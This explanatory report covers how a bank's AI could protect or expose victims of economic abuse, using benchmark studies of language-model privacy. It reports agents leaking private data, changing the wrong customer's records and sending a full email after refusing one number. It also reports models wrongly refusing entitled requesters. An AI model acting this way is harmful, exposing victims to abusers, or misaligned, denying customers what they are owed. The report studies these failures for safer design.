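These counts include only the abuse that people complained about. A debt eventually produces a letter or a bad credit score, but a partner who quietly reads the statements may leave no sign that would prompt a complaint. The counts therefore probably understate the kind of abuse that a disclosure by an AI could assist.

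Some abusers redirected the bank's emails so that their partners never saw the statements, or gave the bank their own phone number for both holders of a joint account so that they received all the warnings. An AI that sends an alert to the number on file may therefore be alerting the abuser.

When victims asked their banks for help, the banks often had no policy that fit their situation. One person's former boyfriend stole their phone and sent himself $10,000, but the payment company refused to treat this as fraud because the two had paid each other before. Other firms demanded proof of abuse. Some victims needed bank records to prove it, but the bank would not release the records without proof. Staff told customers to resolve the matter with the abuser, and one teller whispered that she believed a customer but would lose her job if she helped. An AI trained on a bank's past calls like these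 would learn to give the same answers.

### Warning signs in text and voice

*Designing Out Economic Abuse in the UK Banking Industry* (Royal, Wiper and Barros Pena, 2025) cites a national survey by the charity Surviving Economic Abuse. One woman in seven said a current or former partner had abused her economically in the past year. For 5% of women, or about 1.2 million, the abuse included the partner controlling the woman's access to her own bank account.

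Royal and Barros Pena's team, from the charity, Northumbria University and City St George's, brought together six victims and six bank employees to design better protections. The group was too small to measure anything, and most of the victims came through charities, but they could explain how abuse gets past a bank's systems. One employee said that a bank grows less suspicious each time a customer pays the same person. That makes sense for detecting fraud by strangers, but repeated and growing payments to a partner can be a sign of control. One woman's former partner sent her abusive messages in payment references. His bank's filter looked for swear words and threats, but his messages contained neither because he had written them to hurt her in particular.

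Surviving Economic Abuse's *Understanding and identifying economic abuse* lists signs for bank staff to watch for, and warns that each can have an innocent explanation. An AI would see only some of these signs.

| Warning sign | In a text chat | On a voice call |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else does all the talking | No, since anyone can type | Often |
| The customer tells the bank to speak to their partner | Yes | Yes |
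| The customer seems frightened or withdrawn | Rarely | Sometimes |
| The customer doesn't know about a recent loan or payment in their name | Yes | Yes |
| The customer asks what the other account holder has been doing | Yes | Yes |
| The customer worries about privacy, or no longer gets post at home | Yes | Yes |
| The customer wants to close a joint account | Yes | Yes |
| The customer withdraws unusual amounts of cash with a partner beside them | Only the cash, from the account records | Only the cash, from the account records |
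| Someone brings a signed form with the rest in different handwriting | No | No |

An AI in a text chat can't see most of what a cashier could. The remaining signs are ambiguous, and a question about a partner's use of the account could come from a victim or an abuser. Anna might ask what Ben has been doing with the account because she fears he is running up debts, but a controlling husband would ask the same about his wife.

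Participants in the UK project suggested that, on voice calls, software could also listen for stress or a second person in the background, provided a human checked the result. Current voice systems are unreliable for this, since some of those on the simulated utility line answered a television as if it were the caller. A second voice may also belong to a child, an interpreter or a carer.

### The Virgin Money letter

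The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4953487* concerns Mrs R, who separated from her husband in December 2019 and moved out. They still had a joint mortgage with Virgin Money. She said he had abused her financially and emotionally, and that he didn't know her new address.

On 16 August 2023 she rang the bank to have her post sent to her new address instead of the mortgaged house. The bank knew that she was vulnerable and told her it would keep her address confidential. Two days later it sent both borrowers a letter confirming each other's correspondence addresses, which gave her husband her new address.

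Mrs R complained the following March. Virgin Money admitted the mistake, paid her £150 and later offered another £100. An investigator at the ombudsman service proposed £2,000, because Mrs R had made clear how much the secrecy mattered and now lived in fear that he might turn up. She accepted the proposal but the bank didn't, so an ombudsman had to decide.

The ombudsman awarded £250 in total, having listened to recordings of Mrs R's calls from 16 August, which predated the letter. In one she said, "he knows where I live". In another she said that her husband had met her neighbour and remarked, "you live next door to my ex". She had told the ombudsman service that this meeting took place after the letter. She later said she had confused the order of events, and that he had only been trying to narrow down the address. The ombudsman thought her husband most likely already knew it.

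The ombudsman service compensates people for the effect of a firm's mistake but does not punish the firm. Mrs R's husband had not contacted or harassed her since the letter, and the ombudsman would not award money for what he might do in future.

That is a defensible way to assess the harm the letter did, but it makes £250 a poor measure of how dangerous the mistake was. Nothing in the decision suggests that Virgin Money considered what the husband knew before it posted the letter, and the same letter could have gone to a man who had spent three years looking for his wife.

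An AI could repeat this error even if its own messages contained no mistakes. It could verify Mrs R's identity, change her address and promise to keep it confidential, and another of the bank's programs could then send the letter. To prevent this, the tool that changes addresses should first list every letter and alert the change will trigger, and who will receive each one. If the AI has no such list, it shouldn't promise confidentiality. It could reply, "Before I change this, a colleague needs to check that your new address won't appear on anyone else's letters."

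### Replies that leak indirectly

The letter included the address, but Ben can also infer facts that a reply doesn't state. Suppose Anna has moved out, opened a savings account he doesn't know about, and told the bank that she is afraid of him. The bank has put a safety flag on her record.

| What could give Anna away | Wording that leaks | Wording that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A notice to both holders | "We write to you at 14 Mill Lane and to Anna at 3 Quay Street." | "We write to you at 14 Mill Lane." |
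| A refusal that confirms the secret account | "I can't discuss Anna's savings account with you." | "I can only discuss accounts you hold. I can't say whether anyone else has an account here." |
| A visible safety flag | "A restriction on this profile stops me from showing that." | "I can show you the joint account. I don't give out other people's contact details." |
| A changed tone | "I have to be careful what I say. Is everyone safe?" | "The joint balance is £1,240. Would you like to see recent payments?" |

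The wording in the last column is true, so the AI doesn't have to lie to protect Anna. But as with questions about suspicious activity reports, it works only if every customer gets the same reply, whether or not there is anything to hide. In symbols:

```
reply(q, s) = reply(q, s′)
```

Here q is Ben's question together with everything he is entitled to see, and s and s′ are any two versions of what he isn't entitled to know, such as "Anna has a savings account" and "Anna has none". The reply must be the same for both versions. It includes everything Ben can observe, such as a delay or a transfer to another team. If the AI sends callers to a specialist only when their partner has a safety flag, a caller can infer the flag from the transfer.

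Surviving Economic Abuse's *For bank and building society staff* recommends that human staff flag sensitive items on the customer's profile, so that colleagues who later speak to the customer or the abuser know the circumstances. According to UK Finance, banks that sign up to its Financial Abuse Code, a voluntary industry standard, also commit to sparing victims from having to repeat their story. Meeting that commitment requires some record. In Ben's conversation, the software gate should read the flag, remove what he may not see, and never pass the flag to the model.

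The joint statement will reveal some facts however carefully the AI words its reply. If the bank deletes an £85 guesthouse payment from the statement, the balance no longer adds up. If it replaces the guesthouse's name with "card payment" while every other entry names a shop, that entry stands out. The bank could use short descriptions on all joint statements, but one employee in the UK project said that customers have been asking for more detail, not less. Having the AI warn Anna about what the statement will show is more practical. The project's participants proposed secret accounts for people planning to leave, and an AI that helps open one should mention that any transfer from the joint account will appear on the joint statement.

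Ben could also learn things from Anna's own conversation if he is reading it. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Talking to customers about economic abuse* suggests opening questions for staff. "Is there something in particular you would like support with today?" could appear in any chat without arousing suspicion, unlike "Do you ever feel that your access to money is controlled?" The charity advises staff with concerns to speak to a customer alone. An AI in a text chat can't tell whether Anna is alone, so it should ask only neutral questions like the first until she has chosen a private channel.

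The bank can offer such a channel to everyone, so that using the menu reveals nothing. Garrett's *Good practice guide for financial services* describes a tool in the app of the UK bank Monzo that lets customers report abuse, set code words and choose safe times for contact. The messages go to a trained team and, unlike an ordinary AI chat, do not appear in the chat history.

Customers can also use a code word to end a conversation that has become unsafe. NatWest International's *Financial abuse* says customers can agree a word that tells staff it may not be safe to go on talking. Isle of Man Bank's *Financial abuse* describes the same service but warns that customers must agree the word in advance and that some staff may not recognise it. An AI could recognise the word every time. It should then close the conversation as it would any other, with something like "Thanks, that's all I need for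 today", because the customer would have to explain an abrupt silence.

A refused loan raises a similar problem. Ben may be making Anna apply for a £10,000 loan that he means to spend. Participants in the UK project suggested letting customers put a private "don't lend to me" flag on their account. The bank would then stop any loan application and give a generic explanation, so that Ben wouldn't suspect Anna or blame her. "The bank can't go ahead with this application at the moment" would work, as long as other applicants sometimes get the same message.

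### When the bank may depart from its usual rules

Australia's data-sharing rules give banks an unusually clear legal basis for withholding information from a joint account holder. CDR Support's *Vulnerable consumers and preventing harm or abuse* says a bank may depart from certain rules if it thinks this is necessary to prevent "physical, psychological or financial harm or abuse". The bank may refuse to share data or to ask a customer for an authorisation. It may also skip steps that normally apply to joint accounts, such as seeking the other holder's approval or showing the sharing on that person's dashboard. The exception protects anyone at risk, including people with no connection to the account.

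Suppose Anna and Ben have a joint account, and Anna wants to share its data with a company that helps people plan a separation. Normally the bank would notify Ben. But if coercion or financial abuse is suspected, the bank may treat the account as Anna's alone when she shares the data, under guidance from Australia's Data Standards Body (2021). Ben then gets no alert and sees no matching entry on his dashboard. The guidance is optional, so the bank's AI must check whether the bank offers this before telling Anna that Ben won't know.

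The exception can also stop Ben from sharing the data to monitor her. This partly answers the objection that no single default suits every case of abuse, but only for people the bank has identified as at risk.

The rules don't specify what happens to old records when a customer no longer counts as vulnerable. If the bank's software removed the flag and restored the normal view, Ben's dashboard might start showing the separation service that Anna used a year ago. CDR Support advises banks to consider whether a particular action would create a real risk, even if the person no longer identifies as vulnerable. The safest default is to keep the entries hidden after the flag is removed.

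Another exception allows a firm to contact someone the customer has chosen in advance. In the US, the brokerage regulator FINRA requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual customer. The broker may ask this person about the customer's health or whereabouts, or raise a concern about exploitation. FINRA's rules don't bind banks, but a bank can offer the same arrangement.

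A trusted contact is not a delegate and has no right to see the account. Suppose Arthur, who is 82, has named his niece Claire as his trusted contact, and his son has begun moving large sums out of Arthur's savings under a power of attorney. An employee who can't reach Arthur may ring Claire to ask whether he is well and whether he has changed his number. The employee may tell her that the bank is worried about his money if she needs to know that to help, but has little reason to read her the list of transfers. If Claire contacts the bank's AI to ask what is going on, the AI should take her message and pass it to staff without confirming that there is a concern. She might be working with the son, or she and Arthur may have fallen out since he named her.

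Some laws allow or require banks to report suspected abuse of an older person without consent. The US Senior Safe Act of 2018 protects financial institutions and certain trained employees from liability when they report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to the authorities, if they act in good faith and with reasonable care. The Act doesn't require them to report, but California requires employees of financial institutions who reasonably suspect financial abuse of an elder to promptly contact adult protective services or the police.

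Laws on reporting financial abuse were written for human employees. If Arthur tells a cashier in California that his son makes him sign things, the cashier must report it. If he tells an AI and nobody reads the conversation, there may be no employee to suspect abuse and report it. A bank that replaces cashiers with an AI should have it quickly send such remarks to trained staff, who can decide whether to report them. The AI shouldn't tell the son that it has passed the remarks on, even though he holds Arthur's power of attorney. If the bank also files a suspicious activity report, the secrecy rules for those reports apply.

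### One alarm in four

An AI that reads every conversation could check each one for coercion. Even if it were fairly good at this, most of its alarms would be wrong, because most conversations involve no coercion. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of 10,000 conversations involve an abused customer. If the AI detects 80% of these and raises a false alarm in 5% of the rest, it will raise 160 correct alarms and 490 false ones.

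| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No abuse | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The chance that an alarm is right is:

```
160 / (160 + 490) = 160 / 650 ≈ 25%
```

So about one alarm in four is correct, and the AI still misses 40 people. These results depend strongly on how common abuse is. If it occurred in only 0.2% of conversations, the same AI would raise about 515 alarms, and 16 of them (3%) would be correct. The UK survey doesn't give the true rate, because it counted women rather than conversations with a bank.

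The bank's response to an alarm should depend on how much harm that response would do if the alarm were false. With 490 false alarms for every 160 correct ones, an automatic response is worthwhile only if it helps each abused customer at least three times as much as it harms each customer flagged by mistake. Offering a choice of contact times easily meets this condition because it harms nobody. Freezing a joint account probably doesn't, because it could block rent payments in hundreds of ordinary households and provoke the abuser in some of the 160 real cases.

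Having trained staff review the alarms reduces false accusations. If staff recognised 80% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, they would confirm 128 real cases and 49 false ones, so 72% of the confirmed cases would be real. But they would have to review 650 conversations, and the bank would miss 72 of the 200 abused customers instead of 40.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses this arrangement for abusive messages in payment references. As Garrett describes it, an AI model scores messages by their content and by the value, frequency and speed of the payments. Specialists review the highest-scoring messages and contact the recipients to discuss what to do. *Controlling spending is not abuse say a fifth of young men*, a UK government announcement from June 2026, reports that UK banks are rolling out similar technology. Coercion in a chat is harder to detect than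 an abusive message, because a coerced customer may write exactly what a willing one would.

### Intervention and the customer's choice

Even when a bank is right to suspect abuse, acting on that suspicion can put the customer at greater risk. Surviving Economic Abuse tells staff not to press customers into action, because the customer is the best judge of whether a change would lead to further harm. UK Finance (2025) likewise promises customers who receive abusive payment references that firms will seek their agreement before acting. Garrett notes that the risk of serious physical harm is highest in the first year after someone leaves an abuser, and that freezing the abuser's account or cutting his credit limit can lead to retaliation.

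The argument for stepping in against a customer's wishes is that being controlled can damage the judgement the bank is deferring to. Garrett reports that nearly half of victims don't recognise what is happening as abuse, and a customer who says she is fine may be saying it because her abuser is listening. These are good reasons to make help easy to find and to ask again later, but weaker reasons to override her, since she knows much more than the bank does about how he will react.

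Abusers also pose as victims. Ben could tell the bank that he is afraid of Anna and ask it to block her from the joint account, which would leave her without money. The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by handling requests for privacy separately from requests to restrict someone else. Any customer should be able to hide their own address or choose a private channel without proving abuse, and an AI can arrange this. If Ben wants to restrict Anna's access to shared money, trained staff should decide, and they should hear from her first if they can reach her safely.

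Ordinary security advice can endanger a customer who does ask for help. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues took 50 questions from a decade of posts in an online forum about stalking and in September 2025 put them to five chatbots: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two made for victims of domestic violence, HopeChat and Ruth. Of the 250 answers, 19.6% contained advice that could increase the danger, destroy evidence or alert the abuser. For example, three of the chatbots suggested unblocking an abusive contact on Facebook to recover old messages, without addressing the risk of renewed contact.

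The specialised chatbots were not reliably safer. The researchers judged that 44% of Ruth's answers failed to account for risks such as escalation, the worst result of the five. HopeChat made fewer unsafe suggestions partly because it avoided specific advice, and more than half its answers contained no substantive technical guidance.

A single damaging suggestion put a whole answer in that category, even if the rest was sound. The study didn't test a bank's chatbot, and newer models may do better, but a bank's AI could easily make the same mistake. If Anna writes that her husband Ben can see her account, the textbook reply is to change her password and remove his phone from the list of trusted devices. Ben would discover within hours that he was locked out, and he would know why.

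Tabassum and colleagues recommend that chatbots give advice in stages, starting with steps that the user can reverse and the abuser is unlikely to notice. They also recommend explaining the consequences and leaving the choice to the user. For Anna, the AI could first offer a conversation by another route, such as a branch visit or a call to a phone that Ben can't reach. There it could help her save copies of statements she may need as evidence, in case she loses access to them. It could then tell her what Ben would notice if she changed the password, and let her decide whether and when to do it. Opening an account in her own name, with a different email address and no paper post, might let her protect her wages without alerting him, provided she doesn't redirect her pay from the joint account until she is ready to leave.

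If a customer writes that she is in immediate danger, the AI should give her the emergency number and bring in trained staff at once. Surviving Economic Abuse thinks a bank should alert the police itself only in extreme circumstances, because a police visit can increase the danger. It advises staff to ask the customer whether she wants the police, and to tell her before they call.

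## How well language models judge who may know what

Much of the protection described so far depends on the model's judgement. A software gate can keep Anna's savings account out of Ben's conversation, but it can't determine how much of a permitted record belongs in a reply. Researchers measure this judgement with privacy-reasoning benchmarks, tests in which a language model has private information and some reason to use it.

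### How a privacy test works

A typical test has five parts. The scenario introduces the people and their relationships. The secret is a fact about one of them that the model has access to. The recipient is whoever will read what the model writes. The task gives the model a legitimate reason to write to that recipient and an incentive to include the secret, which would make the answer more complete. Finally, a scorer, often a second language model, checks whether the model revealed the secret.

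*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks of this kind. Suppose an AI assistant speaks for an employee in a work group chat, and its notes record that she has a chronic illness and wants to avoid extra work. When a colleague asks whether she can take on another project, the assistant should act on her preference without mentioning the illness.

The choice of scorer matters a great deal for joint accounts. Suppose Ben asks the bank's AI about a £180 payment that Anna made from their joint account. The table shows how three kinds of scorer would grade three replies.

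| Reply to Ben | Scorer counts any fact about Anna as a leak | Scorer counts only facts Ben may not know | Scorer also penalises withholding what Ben may know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It went to the clinic on Tuesday." | Wrong | Right | Right |
| "I can't discuss another customer's payments." | Right | Right | Wrong |
| "It went to the clinic, and Anna has also opened a savings account." | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

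Only the scorer in the last column matches the ordinary rules for joint accounts. If a bank chose its AI using the first scorer, it would get one that refuses to show Ben his own statement. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) describes a more careful scorer, which records separately whether a disclosure was necessary for the task and whether the recipient was authorised to receive it.

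Hussain and colleagues summarise three of the first tests, which were simpler. ConfAIde (2023) had four levels of difficulty, and GPT-4 inappropriately released private information about 39% of the time. PrivacyLens (2024) turned 493 short descriptions of information flows into stories, and then into tasks for an AI with tools. Leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of the interactions, and a model's answers to questions about privacy did not reliably predict what it did during a task. CI-Bench (2024) tested whether models could handle dialogues and emails appropriately. They generally understood the setting but struggled when a conversation covered several topics.

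### A grid of recipients and facts

These early tests had one recipient at a time. Ruzzetti and colleagues wrote 562 group conversations set in workplaces, with teams of 20 people. The assistant speaks for one team member and has notes from that person's private conversations with colleagues. Each conversation ends with a colleague asking the assistant a question in front of everyone.

They describe the problem as a grid with a row for each recipient and a column for each fact. Applied to Anna and Ben, part of the grid might look like this:

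| | Joint balance | Clinic payment | Anna's savings | Anna's new address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carer with a mandate for household bills | Yes | No | No | No |

A message is acceptable only if every person who receives it may know every fact in it:

```
For a message with facts F, sent to recipients R:

  acceptable  =  may_know(r, f) for every r in R and every f in F
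  number of cells to check  =  N × K
```

A message that gives K facts to N recipients requires N × K decisions about who may know what, and wrongly sharing one fact with one recipient makes the whole message a leak. For example, a letter to both Anna and Ben may include the joint balance and the clinic payment, but not Anna's new address, because Ben may not know it. With two recipients and three facts, that letter requires six decisions. A message giving five facts to 19 colleagues requires 95.

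To measure the effect of the audience, Ruzzetti and colleagues gave each model the same material under two conditions. In one, only the person asking would see the reply, and in the other, the whole group would. Both conditions included a note on who should not receive the sensitive information. When the whole group would see the reply, leaks rose from 9.9% to 23.5% of replies for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14.2% to 26.7% for GPT-5.5. They also rose for four of the five smaller open models, but fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B.

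In the main test, the models had no such note and had to infer what was private. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked private information in 39.1% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 49.0%. The models leaked less with the note, which suggests that a bank should tell its AI explicitly what each person may know. But even with the note, about a quarter of group replies leaked, so instructions alone are a poor safeguard for a letter or shared inbox that both holders read.

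A strict privacy instruction reduced leaks in the main test to about 9% for both models, but it also made them less helpful. The share of GPT-5.5's replies that used at least one useful preference or constraint from the notes fell from 82.0% to 65.8%. A prompt that took the model through the privacy decision in steps reduced helpfulness less, with GPT-5.5 giving a useful answer in 71.9% of conversations and leaking in 12.9%. At a bank, some of the less helpful replies would wrongly withhold information from people entitled to it.

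Ruzzetti and colleagues also tried to find out why models leaked by asking them simpler questions about 200 of the cases. They asked who was in the conversation, who had already heard the secret, and whether one person, or the whole group, should hear it. Small Llama models often lost track of the people. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, most leaks occurred where the model had either misjudged what suited the group or answered every simpler question correctly. To test its AI, a bank therefore has to give it Ben's question, with Anna's new address in view, and read the reply. Asking the AI whether Ben may know the address isn't enough.

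These percentages don't apply to a bank, mainly because the grid in *MuPPET* is less detailed than the idea behind it. The employees never said who was allowed to know what, so the scorer counted any disclosure of private information as a leak, whoever received it. The assistant also serves one person, and everyone else is an outsider, whereas a bank has duties to both Anna and Ben, and each is entitled to some facts about the other.

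To fill in the grid, the model must also identify whom a record concerns. Hussain and colleagues tested this with 97 scenarios about things like group photos, contact lists and shared calendars. Six of the eight models recognised in more than 90% of cases that the data belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the people besides the main subject.

The models also had to judge whether sharing was appropriate, and five of the eight scored below 77%. The correct answer was always "no", so a program that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't detect a model that wrongly says "no", which matters for joint accounts because the correct answer to an ordinary question there is usually "yes". The models came from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so their scores are also limited evidence about current systems.

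### Shared systems and newer models

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a shared account because it specifies which users may see each fact. In its 265 scenarios, teams share one AI system for decisions such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. The paper also labels each fact by whether it should affect the decision.

The two labels can differ. A doctor's report that a patient is unstable should affect the discharge decision, but a colleague's medical appointment should not affect who gets a software task, even if the manager knows about it. Banks need the same distinction. Ben can see Anna's clinic payment, but it is irrelevant if he asks whether the rent has gone out.

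Gupta and colleagues tested eight models, including some from the second half of 2026. In one arrangement, a single AI held everyone's information. In another, each user had a separate AI that held only that user's information and had to ask the other AIs for the rest. All the models had a strong instruction to protect privacy. In the table, an irrelevant fact is one that should not have affected the decision.

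| Model | Irrelevant facts passed on, single AI | Needed facts gathered, single AI | Irrelevant facts passed on, separate AIs | Facts that reached the wrong user, separate AIs | Needed facts gathered, separate AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 98.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 90.6% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 97.9% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 55.4% |

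Dividing the information among separate AIs helped privacy a good deal, but partly because the AIs shared less of everything. GPT-6 Astra reached the correct decision in 76.3% of runs when it held all the information, but in only 41.9% when separate AIs had to ask each other for it. A bank can avoid much of this trade-off because its software gate can look up what Ben may see and give the model exactly that, whereas the AIs in the test had to work out what to share by talking to each other.

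The rates are higher than a customer would see in a single conversation. Gupta and colleagues ran every scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it came out in any run. They also measured what the AI collected or told other AIs before it made its decision, not what appeared in a final reply to a customer. For the single AI, they set the share of facts reaching the wrong user at 100% by definition because all the users shared that AI, so this figure does not measure a model's judgement.

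The most useful finding for a bank is that the rate of leaks depends on the kind of fact. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the single AI, it disclosed purely personal facts with no bearing on the task 0.2% of the time. It disclosed private details attached to a fact the task did need 35.7% of the time. For example, a scheduler needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she is seeing a doctor. It disclosed facts that only looked relevant 42.9% of the time.

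Account entries nearly always show the amount and the payee on the same line. If a carer asks why Anna's current account is £180 short, the amount answers the question, but the entry also names the clinic she paid. An AI that reliably avoids volunteering information about Anna's savings might still tell the carer that she went to the clinic on Tuesday. When the carer has no right to know the payee, the bank can reduce this risk by giving the model a version of the entry that leaves it out. In the test, adding cleaned versions of the facts and marking what was private greatly reduced leaks, but someone had to know in advance what to remove.

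When Gupta and colleagues gave separate AIs a shared memory as well as private notes, the share of facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0%, depending on the privacy instruction, to 35.6–50.0%. The AIs sent each other fewer private details in messages but saved many more where others could read them. This supports filing Anna's conversations under her own login instead of the joint account.

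### A real need and the wrong person

An irrelevant fact is easier to withhold than one that somebody really needs. The November 2026 simulations by Ebead and colleagues distinguish a real need for information from the right to receive it. One language model played a private individual with information to protect, and another tried to get it. The table uses their example of a shopper's home address and gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's results for all scenarios of the same kind.

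| Situation | Who asks for the address | Right response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers are comparing laptops | Another shopper | Withhold | Withheld every time |
| Shoppers are comparing laptops | A shopper who works for a courier | Withhold | Mostly withheld |
| The shopper has ordered a laptop | The shop's marketing team | Withhold | Leaked more often than to the courier worker |
| The shopper has ordered a laptop | The shop's delivery team | Share | Shared every time |

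All four models compared sometimes leaked information in situations like the marketing team's. Rewording the need didn't prevent this. In the student refund case, the holder gave a fellow student the bank details under three different wordings. The same thing happened with less sensitive facts, such as a birth date or marital status.

Banks will often get requests that have a legitimate purpose but come from someone who may not be entitled to the information. If a man asks how much his dead father had in the bank, someone needs that figure for probate, but the executor may be his sister. A daughter may be trying to pay a care home bill that is due, but hold only a health and welfare power of attorney. An AI that considers only whether the request makes sense would answer both of them.

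Ebead and colleagues also found the opposite error. Characters given memories of being careful with strangers sometimes refused people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to play the scenarios. In one, a university worker needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend, and the model called it a social engineering attack. Making a bank's AI more suspicious could therefore stop some impostors but also turn away a legitimate executor.

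The study had only 36 main scenarios, and the activities differed between the four kinds of scenario, so the legitimacy of the need may not explain the whole difference. Its characters were also deciding whether to reveal their own information. A bank's AI, unlike a shopper in a chat, can check an authority record, and it should rely on that record to determine the recipient's role.

### Vague requests and whole documents

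People rarely specify every fact they want shared. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 AI agents that work across a person's messages, calendar, shopping list and other apps. For example, a user might ask the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, which is stored alongside the user's personal shopping. Each of the 117 scenarios specifies items the agent must share and items it must leave out, so an agent can't score well by sharing nothing.

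On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% and included everything it should have in 81.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the task required, at 96.6%, but leaked in 98.3%. Task performance is therefore a poor guide to how well a model protects privacy, and a bank that picks the model with the best customer service scores could pick one of the worst for privacy.

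Refusals can make a model look safer than it is, so Goel and Gurevych also calculated how often each model leaked when it did respond:

```
leak rate when the model responds  =  L / (1 − R)
```

One model leaked information in only 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused to respond in 41.9% of them. When it did respond, it leaked information about 32% of the time (0.188 / 0.581).

These results come from a stress test. An automated search generated the scenarios and kept those in which other AI agents had completed the task and leaked information, so ordinary requests would produce fewer leaks. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the 67.9% figure. This kind of request still matters to a bank, because "send me everything for the tax return" leaves the AI to decide which accounts and whose payments to include.

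An AI can refuse to give a fact and still reveal it by handing over a document that contains it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers probed a group of AI agents for two weeks. One agent, running on the model Kimi K2.5, managed a fictional man's email. A message in the mailbox contained his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details. The agent refused when someone with no right to the information asked for the Social Security number in the email, but sent the full email, with nothing removed, when the same kind of outsider asked for it.

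The researchers were looking for failures, not measuring how often they occur, so the case shows only that this failure can happen. A bank's AI could fail in the same way by refusing to tell Ben where Anna lives and then sending him a copy of last month's letter, which has her address at the top. The check has to cover everything the AI is about to send, including the contents of attachments, because Ben's request may not contain the words "address" or "Anna".

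Longer conversations give a model more chances to reveal information it shouldn't. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) paired language models in 4,410 combinations of people and tasks, such as a tenant negotiating with a landlord. For some models, leaks rose up to threefold when the conversation lasted six turns instead of one. Models that shared more of the information a task required also tended to share more unnecessary information. All seven models were fairly small and open, so it is uncertain whether the largest current models would follow the same pattern.

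The leak rates in this test ran from under 1% to about 5%, far below those in *MuPPET*, but the lower rates don't mean the models were safer, because the two studies measured leaks differently. Sharma and colleagues counted the share of private facts that came out in full, whereas Ruzzetti and colleagues counted the share of conversations in which the private information came out. If a model reveals two of the 50 facts it should keep to itself, and one is a customer's address, it has leaked 4% of the facts, but the conversation still contains a leak that matters to that customer.

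### Tests with customers and accounts

Customer-service tests have a more suitable setting but often assume one customer per account. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents cope with customers who are anxious, angry or sad, which would be useful for a bank that serves bereaved people. Fifty of its 580 tasks take place at a bank, but the bank's policy allows the AI to help only one user per conversation and requires it to deny any request about another user.

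Under that policy, an AI that refused a daughter with a valid power of attorney would be following its instructions. As in the Rho-Bank test, the scorer checks whether the AI completed the task, not whether it told the right person the right things. A high score would therefore show only that the AI can finish a banking task for an irritable customer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, took 87 tasks from an online shop benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one asking for help. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When the other customer's record came first, 13 AI agents disclosed some of that customer's data in about 92% of conversations. In about a quarter of conversations, they changed that customer's records or used that customer's payment method.

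The models had little chance of noticing the mistake, because the tool gave no sign that a second customer existed. Two of the newest Claude and GPT models also made changes to the wrong account in about one conversation in five. In separate tests, the newest models investigated a second record whenever the tool mentioned one, and then did not act on the wrong record. Zhao and colleagues tried several other search tools, with simulated customers who knew their own street address:

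| What the search tool does | Conversations that disclosed the other customer's data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match, with the other customer first | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns both records | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Returns both, with part of each street address hidden | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns nothing until the customer gives a matching street address | 0% | 66.5% |

Hiding part of the address worked less well than the 7.6% suggests. The agents often read out both street names to find out which customer they were talking to. This revealed the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where the researchers could check for it. The last tool avoided the problem because it didn't give the model either record until the customer had supplied the street. This result strongly supports putting the comparison in a software gate.

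However, a street address would not distinguish a father and son who share a name and a home. Zhao and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the detail can pass their check, so a real system also needs proper authentication. The other customer in their test was a stranger with no right to any of the requester's information, whereas the son might be an authorised user on his father's card.

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports the closest test to the problem of joint accounts. Huyut built a simulated bank with a 1,746-word manual and gave AI agents 156 cases, each with two customer messages. One group of cases concerns access by other people. The manual forbids the AI to disclose account information to anyone but the customer, including a spouse, unless that person is a joint holder or registered representative. The scorer counts forbidden disclosures and wrongful refusals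 as separate errors, so an AI that refused everyone would fail.

Huyut ran four open models in five set-ups, which differed in what information the model received and whether anything checked its output. The table gives the results for the cases about other people's access.

| Set-up | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Software looks up the records before the model answers | 88% |
| The model looks things up itself, with the manual in view | 85% |
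| The model has to search for the relevant rules | 100% |
| The model also sees a long customer history | 94% |
| A second copy of the model reviews each action and message | 90% |

These results are much better than those from the workplace tests. Clear rules probably help, since the manual specifies who may receive what, while the assistants in *MuPPET* had to guess. But an AI that mishandled even one such request in ten would fail many customers at a big bank. The rates also combine both kinds of error, so they don't show whether the AI told a spouse too much or turned away a joint holder.

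The differences between the set-ups may be partly chance. The 156 cases came from only 39 basic situations spread over 11 groups of rules, an average of fewer than four situations per group. The perfect score in the third row is therefore weak evidence that hiding the manual from the model improves its judgement, especially as that set-up did worst overall.

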